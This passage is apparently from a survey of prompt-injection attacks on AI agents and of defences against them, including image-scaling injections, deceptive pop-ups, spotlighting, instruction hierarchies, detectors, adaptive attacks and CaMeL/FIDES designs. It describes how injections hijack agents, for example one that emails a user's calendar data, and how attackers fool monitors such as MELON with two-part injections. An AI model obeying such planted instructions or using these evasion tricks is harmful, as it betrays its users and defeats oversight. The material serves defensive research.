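Software often shrinks a large picture before passing it to the encoder. In Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm showed that a picture can look harmless at full size and contain legible instructions once it has shrunk. Each pixel *q* of the small picture is a weighted sum of pixels *pᵢ* in the large one:

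*q* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

Bicubic interpolation, a common method for shrinking images, computes each pixel of the small picture from a sum over 16 pixels in the large one, and some of the 16 count much more than others. By adjusting mainly the pixels that count most, an attacker can control the small picture while changing the large one relatively little.

The optimisation targets the resizing software, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but does need to know how the product resizes images. Trail of Bits worked this out by submitting test patterns. Once the image is resized, the model reads the instructions as ordinary writing, so the attack also worked on closed systems, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Genspark agent. In a demonstration on Gemini's command-line tool, the user uploaded a picture and the tool emailed data from the user's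 Google Calendar to the attacker. This was possible because the tool was configured to approve every tool call without asking the user. The post gives no success rates and reports no fix.

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or show users the exact image the model receives. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. Audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, can also expose hidden content, according to the abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk.

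### Deceptive content on the screen

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots can also fail without reading anything that looks like an attack. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. The pop-up's button led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a malicious download, but the address appeared only in the page's code, not on the screen. This is close to phishing, and the pop-up's wording would be normal on a genuine site.

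The researchers tested one agent that received only screenshots and another that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without a defence, the attacker achieved its goal in 92.0% of runs against the screenshot-only agent and 89.3% against the other. Most defences hardly changed these rates. SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of injection in screenshots, reduced them to 24.3% and 15.9%. The researchers then allowed an attacking model up to ten attempts per page to revise the pop-up using the defence's feedback, and the rates against SnapGuard rose to 78.3% and 80.6%.

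Averaged over all defences, the revised attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on each agent. That average reflects the weakness of the agents as much as that of the defences, since nearly every pop-up already worked on the undefended agents. The SnapGuard result is more informative, because that defence had worked until the attacker adapted. The revised pages also worked on agents built on two other open models, with average success between 84% and 95%. The study included no closed models.

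Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack on the original pop-ups, but it flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other. Harmless and malicious pop-ups can look alike on the screen, so the detector had little basis for telling them apart. Looking for crude or unnatural images would not help much either. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that operate phone apps and found all of them vulnerable, and the realism of the injected content did not predict whether an attack succeeded.

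### Reading the text out first

One defence uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the writing from an image so that a text detector can check it. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three versions of this defence, along with simpler ones, on the images they had tuned against the undefended models. The table shows the share of attacks that still produced the exact tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
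|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning to the model | 32% | 3% | 16% |
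| OCR of all text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models, even though the attacker had not adapted to any of the defences. Shrinking the image worked best on GPT-5.5, but Trail of Bits used the same operation to reveal hidden text.

In all three OCR versions the model still received the original picture, so removing an injection from the extracted text did not remove it from the input. A developer could pass on only the text, which would keep optimised pixels away from the main model, but the assistant could then no longer answer questions about a photograph or the layout of a form. The OCR program in these tests was itself a multi-modal model, GPT-5-mini, which an attacker could also target.

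Once OCR extracts legible or faint writing from an image, text detectors can check it, subject to whatever weaknesses those detectors have. If the writing appears only after resizing, the OCR program must read the resized image, because the original may contain nothing legible. OCR can't extract instructions from optimised pixels, because they contain no words. From Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups, it would extract only an ordinary request to sign in.

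A transcript of a recording has the same gap, because Chen, Wang and colleagues could hide their changes in music. They tested a detector that distorts the sound and checks how much the model's output changes, but it did little better than guessing. Another detector, which examined the model's attention, caught 93% of the altered recordings. The researchers then made recordings that drew less of the model's attention. The detector caught 69% of these, and the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

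## Training, marking and filtering, and how they fail against adaptive attackers

There are four common ways to try to keep an email assistant from obeying an instruction planted in a supplier's email. The application can mark the email as untrusted. The developer can train the model to give such text less authority. A detector can scan the email for instructions, or the software can run a separate test of how a model reacts to the email. Developers of these defences have often reported attack success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The attacks broke most of them with success rates above 90%.

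### Marking untrusted content

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) described three ways to mark a document so that a model can distinguish the document from its instructions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. In each case the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

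The researchers tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection telling the model to drop its task and return a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for roughly half of them or more, depending on the task. A warning in the system prompt barely lowered that rate, and delimiters halved it. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8% for answering questions about it. Encoding reduced it the most, to 0.0% and 1.8%, but made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at the tasks themselves, though GPT-4 could handle encoded text.

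All 1,000 injections were variations on one simple attack, written without knowledge of the defence. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could add their own delimiters. Datamarking is harder to forge, because the application can choose a character that normal text never contains and delete it from any incoming text.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines why marking works. The researchers inserted a marker into emails every eight characters, then varied the set-up. They found that the markers helped mainly by breaking the key words of an injection into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. They therefore expected weaker protection against attacks in some languages. If they are right, the protection depends partly on the injection's wording, which the attacker can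 change.

Prompt sandwiching, an even simpler defence, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with spotlighting on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and some of the data it reads contains injections. The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and five fixed attacks. The average attack success rate was 33.3% with no defence, 29.1% with spotlighting and 17.1% with sandwiching. Spotlighting made almost no difference against an attack that imitated the markers of a chat template (45.7% versus 46.2%).

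### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its inputs in roughly the order given in OpenAI's documentation, with the system message at the top and tool results at the bottom (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to.

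The training data therefore had to cover both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To get realistic injections for web pages, they rewarded another model for writing ones that worked.

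"The Instruction Hierarchy" reported a 63% improvement in resistance to requests for the system prompt, and over 30% for jailbreaks, though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests, which the researchers expected more data to fix. The training also treated every instruction found on a web page or in a tool result as one to ignore, which is a harder problem. This rule suits a summariser, but it would stop an agent from following a recipe or a project's setup file.

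OpenAI has since built the hierarchy into GPT-OSS-20B, one of its open models. He and colleagues ran their five fixed attacks on it and still found an average success rate of 47.3%.

The ranking also relies on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to anything that arrives under a privileged label, including text that an attacker has mislabeled. The levels are also coarse. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method trains more than three or four levels, and the paper proposes five.

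StruQ and SecAlign train specifically against injections in data. In the version of StruQ's method that He and colleagues describe for agents, the developer first records what the model does with a clean email. The developer then adds an injection and trains the model to do the same thing anyway. If *aₜ* is the recorded action at step *t* and *H′ₜ* is everything the model has read by then, injection included, training minimises:

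*L*(*θ*) = −E[ Σ log *π*( *aₜ* | *H′ₜ* ) ]

Here *π* is the probability that the model, with weights *θ*, gives to the recorded action. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a response that follows the user over one that follows the injection. Meta SecAlign applies this approach to Llama models, and its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. In all these methods, the training injections came from templates or were written by hand.

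ASIDE changes the model's input instead, by giving instructions and data different embeddings. Every vector from the supplier's email then enters the attention sum with a mark of where it came from, which the supplier can't remove by rewording the email. The later layers still mix the vectors, and the model has to learn from training what the mark means. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested ASIDE on Llama-3.1-8B with fixed injections, and the share that the model followed fell from 49.1% to 5.7%. ASIDE was not among the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

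### Detectors

A detector is usually a small classifier that reads the email separately from the main model and estimates the chance that it contains an injection. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are all versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, fine-tuned on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published the design of Model Armor, its commercial detector. When a detector's score passes a threshold, the software blocks or removes the text.

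Detectors are popular because a company can add one without changing the main model. They learn to recognise attacks from past examples, but an injection can look like routine office business. A note that company policy requires a certain step before a meeting can be moved may be true or may be an attack, and the note alone is often not enough to determine which. Forged authorisation is hard for any detector to catch for the same reason.

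### Secrets and second runs

Data Sentinel gives the email to a separate model and tells it to repeat a secret key while ignoring the email. If the key is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed something in the email instead, and Data Sentinel flags the email. The developers fine-tuned this model to be thrown off by injections that a normal model might resist. They reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no injections.

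MELON runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and the software records the agent's tool calls. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results from the first. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the sets of tool calls in the two runs, MELON raises an alarm when they overlap:

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ≠ ∅

One way to detect an injection is to run the agent again on the same email with a different user request. A tool call caused by the original request should disappear in the second run. If the agent tries to forward the invoice both times, the email is the likely cause. This works only if the injection has the same effect in both runs, and an attacker who knows about the second run can try to make the effects differ.

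Both methods slow the agent down. He et al. found that an agent using Qwen3-4B took 2 to 3.5 times as long to complete harmless AgentDojo tasks with MELON as it did with no defense, and 3 to 10 times as long with Data Sentinel.

### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next ones.

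In their search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a sample of earlier attempts, with the system's responses, and writes eight new ones. The software plants each in a simulated email or web page and runs the agent. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a plain record of success or failure would not show which failures came close. The software stores the best attempts, deliberately keeping some of different lengths and styles, and draws on them for the next round.

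The other three methods follow the same loop. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model gets five tries per session, and training changes its weights to favour attempts that scored well. The gradient attack calculates which tokens to swap, and the researchers used it on only one of the jailbreak defences. The last method was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again.

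The table gives the search attack's results for two of the study's four models on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | User tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
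| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The trained models did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with the reported 2%. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case the researchers tried. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the target model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

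The study's main result for spotlighting is that attack success rose from about 1% with a fixed attack to over 95% with adaptive attacks. The 1% comes from combining spotlighting with the Meta SecAlign model, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success only from 30% to 28%, so it provided little protection even before the attacks were adapted.

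GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of what a fixed test can miss. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A company that ran only the fixed test would have measured perfect security for an undefended agent. GPT-5 Mini was also the model on which some defences helped, with spotlighting reducing the adaptive rate to 47%. The researchers believe a larger budget would also have broken it, but they didn't test this. These are 2025 models, and developers report far lower rates for their successors.

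People did better than the search attack on the 29 scenarios it shared with the competition. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

### Why the attacks worked

Each defence relies on an assumption about what an injection looks like or does, and the successful attacks didn't match it. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so attackers presented their own request as a step the agent had to complete before it could do that task. The reminder then didn't weaken the attack and may have strengthened it. The injected text usually imitated a system message when the defence was StruQ, and often read like an administrative note when the defence was a detector.

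Data Sentinel looks for input that distracts a model from its assigned task. The successful attack redefined the task's terms and presented the new task as a way of doing the old one, so the input didn't seem to change the subject. For MELON, the attacking model wrote a two-part injection that told the agent to act during normal work but behave harmlessly if its job was to summarise.

The search attack also tried other languages, codes and file formats, but the researchers noticed no strategy in any of its attempts that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet. The attack was effective because it quickly found which known trick a given defence didn't stop.

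### What the attackers knew and spent

The study assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works, a standard assumption in security because designs tend to leak. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the search attacker saw the detectors' confidence scores, but the human participants did not know whether a defence was in place. The results for MELON give a rough measure of how much this knowledge helped. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about MELON and in 95% with full details.

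The researchers set no limit on computing power in principle, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of effort. They argue that encryption is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, whereas a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors offers no comparable protection. In practice the search needed few queries. It stopped after 800 per scenario, and where it succeeded, the median ranged from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence.

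This settles whether the defences are secure in the cryptographer's sense, but a company choosing a defence also wants to know how much harder it makes an attack. The study contains only hints about that. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of human submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON still counts as broken because some submissions got through, but a criminal with only a few tries would be less likely to succeed against it. Other figures from the competition don't measure protection. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when spotlighting was on, presumably because participants differed in skill and number of attempts.

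A real attacker also has less information than the study's attackers had. A stranger who emails a company usually can't see which tools its assistant called or what score the detector gave. If the product is on sale, they can practise on their own copy, but it may be set up differently from the company's. The defences may therefore stop a larger share of careless attacks than the table suggests. Nasr and colleagues make this point about detectors, which they recommend as a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

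### Training on more attacks

StruQ and Meta SecAlign were trained on injections prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that this approach also failed in research on image classifiers, where only training against attacks optimised during training gave meaningful robustness. Developers of language models have moved in this direction. They train one model to attack another, collect the injections that work, and retrain the target on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

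He and colleagues found that a better attacker doesn't always provide better training data. They compared RL-Hammer, which Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, with PISmith, which was published later. Both attackers learn by reinforcement. Across 560 practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

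The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning, then tested it with three attacks it had not been trained on. The highest success rate among the three was 47.5% against the model trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives the counts as 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40.

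Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings that the researchers tried, which included a second model and a second training method. Apart from the 19 against 11, though, the gaps were only one or two tasks, and one of them favoured PISmith's data. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger model, but weak evidence that it makes the model weaker.

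The suggested explanation is that the attacks are repetitive. An attacker rewarded for each success will find one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and use it everywhere. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these apply to wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its measure by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist only a few tricks.

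PIPETTE, the researchers' alternative, rewards new techniques. One model describes how each successful injection works, leaving out names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces the descriptions to a dictionary of 32 basic techniques. For each new injection, another model rates how fully the known techniques explain it, on a scale *E* from 0 to 1. If *S* is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, the extra reward is:

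*r* = *S* × (1 − *E*)

An attack that fails earns nothing, and neither does one that the dictionary already explains completely.

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Training also has to stop the agent from simply giving up when data looks suspicious. An ordinary reward is zero both when the agent obeys the attacker and when it abandons the task, so it doesn't tell the agent which mistake it made. PIPETTE therefore scores each token *y* of the agent's output separately, by comparing how likely the token would be if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if they had told it to obey:

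*r*(*y*) = log [ *π*( *y* | ignore ) / *π*( *y* | obey ) ]

SecOPD trains a model to act on a contaminated email as it would on the clean version. The table compares the resulting agents with others on the same 40 tasks. Both attacks are adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task.

| Model and defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
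| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The agents also stayed useful. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of harmless tasks after PIPETTE training and 61.86% before.

These are the best results for any trained defence in the comparison, but they come from a much weaker attacker than the one that broke Meta SecAlign. He and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta SecAlign on an 8-billion-parameter model looks fairly safe against the small attacker, with an attack success rate of 12.5%, but the large attacker broke it on a 70-billion-parameter model in 96% of scenarios. The two figures can't be compared directly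 because the models and tasks also differ. Still, PIPETTE's 0% to 10% doesn't show what a determined attacker would achieve. The search prompts also contained nothing about how PIPETTE works.

As a deliberate stress test, the researchers used 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. Each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a larger budget might raise the rates, and that nobody has checked the scores a model gives new techniques against human judgement. They attacked and retrained only once, and a second round might find weaknesses that the retraining introduced.

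### Security at the expense of content

An attack success rate near zero can also hide damage to the user's work. Suppose the user asks for a translation of the supplier's email, including the sentence about the invoice. An ordinary security test gives the same score to a model that translates the sentence and one that leaves it out, because both resisted the attack, even though only the first did what the user asked.

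Hermon and colleagues built a benchmark that distinguishes whether a model follows an injected instruction, treats it as data, or drops it. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a text, and the injected sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. If the answer contains "California", the model has followed the injection. If the list includes Stanford, the model has treated the sentence as data, and if not, it has dropped it. The benchmark has 1,168 such cases, covering translation, editing, extraction and counting. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't follow the injection, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't drop the injected text.

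None of the 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama-3.3-70B with no defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity. More reasoning generally improved security and had little effect on fidelity.

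On Llama-3.1-8B, defences with similar security had quite different effects on the text. DefensiveTokens adds a few optimised tokens to the prompt.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Followed the injection | Dropped the text | Treated it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

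The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both translate a question and answer it, and some outputs fit none of the columns. With SecAlign, the model did the task correctly in many of the cases that had been hijacked, while with DefensiveTokens it mostly deleted the sentence. For ASIDE, at least 30% of outputs fit no column. These include refusals, incoherent text and wrong answers.

The benchmark uses fixed injections, so its security figures are weak evidence of how well a defense resists adaptive attackers. Scores like SecAlign's 99.3% collapsed in the earlier study. The losses in fidelity still matter, because they affect users even when attacks are weak or absent.

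Some of the loss is avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further, teaching it that treating injected text as data was best, dropping it was second best, and following it was worst. On editing tasks, which the extra training did not include, the model kept the text as data in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.2%. It followed the injection in 0.7% of cases, down from 1.1%.

Where the software can't tell whether a sentence is an attack and has to keep it or drop it, the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let *α* be the probability that the sentence is malicious, *C*ₛ the cost of a successful attack and *C*_f the cost of losing legitimate text. Keeping the sentence has an expected cost of *αC*ₛ, and dropping it costs (1 − *α*)*C*_f. Dropping is cheaper when:

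*α* > *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*ₛ)

If an attack would do 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate sentence, as it might for an agent that makes payments, the software should drop any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. If the ratio is reversed, as it might be for a translation service, the software should drop only sentences with more than a 99% chance of being malicious. A vendor that sells both customers the same detector with the same threshold will therefore serve at least one of them badly.

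### False alarms

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 10 contain an injection, and its detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail. It will catch 9 of the 10 attacks. It will also flag 1% of the other 99,990 emails, which is about 1,000. The chance that a flagged email is really malicious is:

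9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If the software deletes flagged mail, the company loses about 1,000 legitimate messages to stop 9 attacks. If an employee reviews the flagged mail instead, they will read about 112 emails for each real attack and may well start approving them without much thought. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless email in 11,000. Lowering its sensitivity would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. The 90% detection rate is also an average over known attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for the kind of message the detector misses.

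These numbers are invented, but the same drawback appears in experiments. Nasr and colleagues found that adding Protect AI's detector or PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the share of user tasks it completed from 74% to 39%. He and colleagues found no drop with PIGuard on Qwen3-4B when the data was clean, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Detectors can also disrupt a user's task when they correctly flag an attack, because many discard the whole email or web page, including whatever the user needed from it. When He and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B with imitation chat markers, PromptGuard held the attack success rate to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, compared with 31.90% with no defence.

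## System designs that limit what injected text can do

A misled model can do harm only through the actions its surrounding software carries out. When the email assistant obeys the supplier's planted sentence, it writes a tool call, and an ordinary program then forwards the invoice. That program can be written to reject the call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats the programs it runs, as an untrusted component that may request anything. A separate program, the reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before the request is carried out. Clever wording in the email has no effect on the monitor, because the monitor applies fixed rules and doesn't interpret the email.

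The defence succeeds as long as the assistant takes no forbidden action, even if the model follows the instructions in the email. But someone has to specify what the assistant may do, which is difficult when its user might ask for almost anything.

### Two models with different powers

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model can instruct the software to display an answer by name without seeing its contents.

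In 2025, Google DeepMind developed this idea into a working system called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it works and which flaw in his own design it fixes.

### CaMeL on one task

Suppose the user types "send the document Bob asked for to the address in his email". CaMeL's privileged model sees this sentence and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A simplified plan, adapted from one of Willison's examples, might look like this:

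```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document does Bob want?", email)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should it go?", email)
document = find_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan line by line. Suppose Bob's email quotes an older message from an outsider, who has planted two instructions in it. One tells any AI assistant to forward the user's contact list, and the other to send the document to the outsider's address.

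The first instruction fails because no line of the plan accesses the contact list, and the only model that reads the instruction can only return a value. Untrusted data can influence which branch of an existing plan runs, but it can't add a step. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity.

The second instruction would have worked against Willison's original design. The quarantined model would have returned the outsider's address instead of Bob's, and the last line would have sent the document there as planned.

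CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Since `address` comes from `email`, the interpreter labels it as untrusted, whatever the address is. Before the interpreter executes `send_email`, it runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. The policy might allow the email if the address is already in the user's contacts, and otherwise require the user's approval.

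If the quarantined model returns Bob's usual address, the document goes out. If it returns the outsider's, the user gets a request for approval. The user gets the same request if Bob did ask for the document at a new address, because both addresses came from the same email and carry the same labels. CaMeL prevents the document from going to an unknown address without approval, but the user still has to work out whether the address is Bob's.

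### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but also that prompt injection was not fully solved. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. With its security policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of the 48 attack-free runs, about half as many as with the policies off. A few injections succeeded when the policies were off. The attack results leave out runs that never finished.

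They also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack by what the attacker needed. In 97 of them, the attack required a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, such as a money transfer when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. A plan written in advance generally stops these attacks without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, so protection depended on the policies.

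The policies block legitimate tasks because several of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file. When a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file, the account number and the amount both come from an untrusted source, so a strict policy blocks the payment. The problem also occurs outside banking. Garby and colleagues cite another team's test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which CaMeL with its policies completed 7 of 21.

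Garby and colleagues built an agent that gets around this with endorsement, an explicit step in the plan that declares a piece of untrusted data trusted for a particular use. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop. Labels can't resolve this case because the user did authorise the agent to follow the file.

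### Labels without a fixed plan

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that tracks data through a program and restricts where it may go. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied it to an agent called FIDES, which chooses each step as it goes instead of writing a whole program first.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result:

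readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read a document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read an email, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks tool calls against two main kinds of policy. One allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The other allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy limits what an injection can leak but doesn't prevent the injection itself.

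Under the first rule, an ordinary agent can't take any consequential actions after it reads one email. A model mixes everything in its context window, so the software has to assume that any untrusted text influenced all later output. FIDES avoids this by replacing the untrusted parts of a tool result with variable names, as in Willison's design. The model can then put an email's text into a Slack message without reading it. The choice of tool and recipient stays trusted, but the body of the message is still untrusted.

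Sometimes the agent needs to know what an email says before it can continue. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the latest emails, FIDES can have a quarantined model check for one and answer only yes or no. An attacker who controls that answer controls one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A second quarantined query then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

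The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without the yes-or-no feature. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies deliberately allowed. The table shows the share of user tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

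| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the policies, except on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, the average lead of FIDES over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

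The security result is clean partly because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company that deploys an agent has no list of the fields attackers will use, and attackers can inject instructions through any field the company wrongly labels as trusted.

The guarantee also covers only direct copying of data. If an agent reads a secret and then chooses which tool to call based on what it found, someone who can watch the tool calls may learn something about the secret. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap deliberately. Closing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything confidential.

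### Passing numbers instead of text

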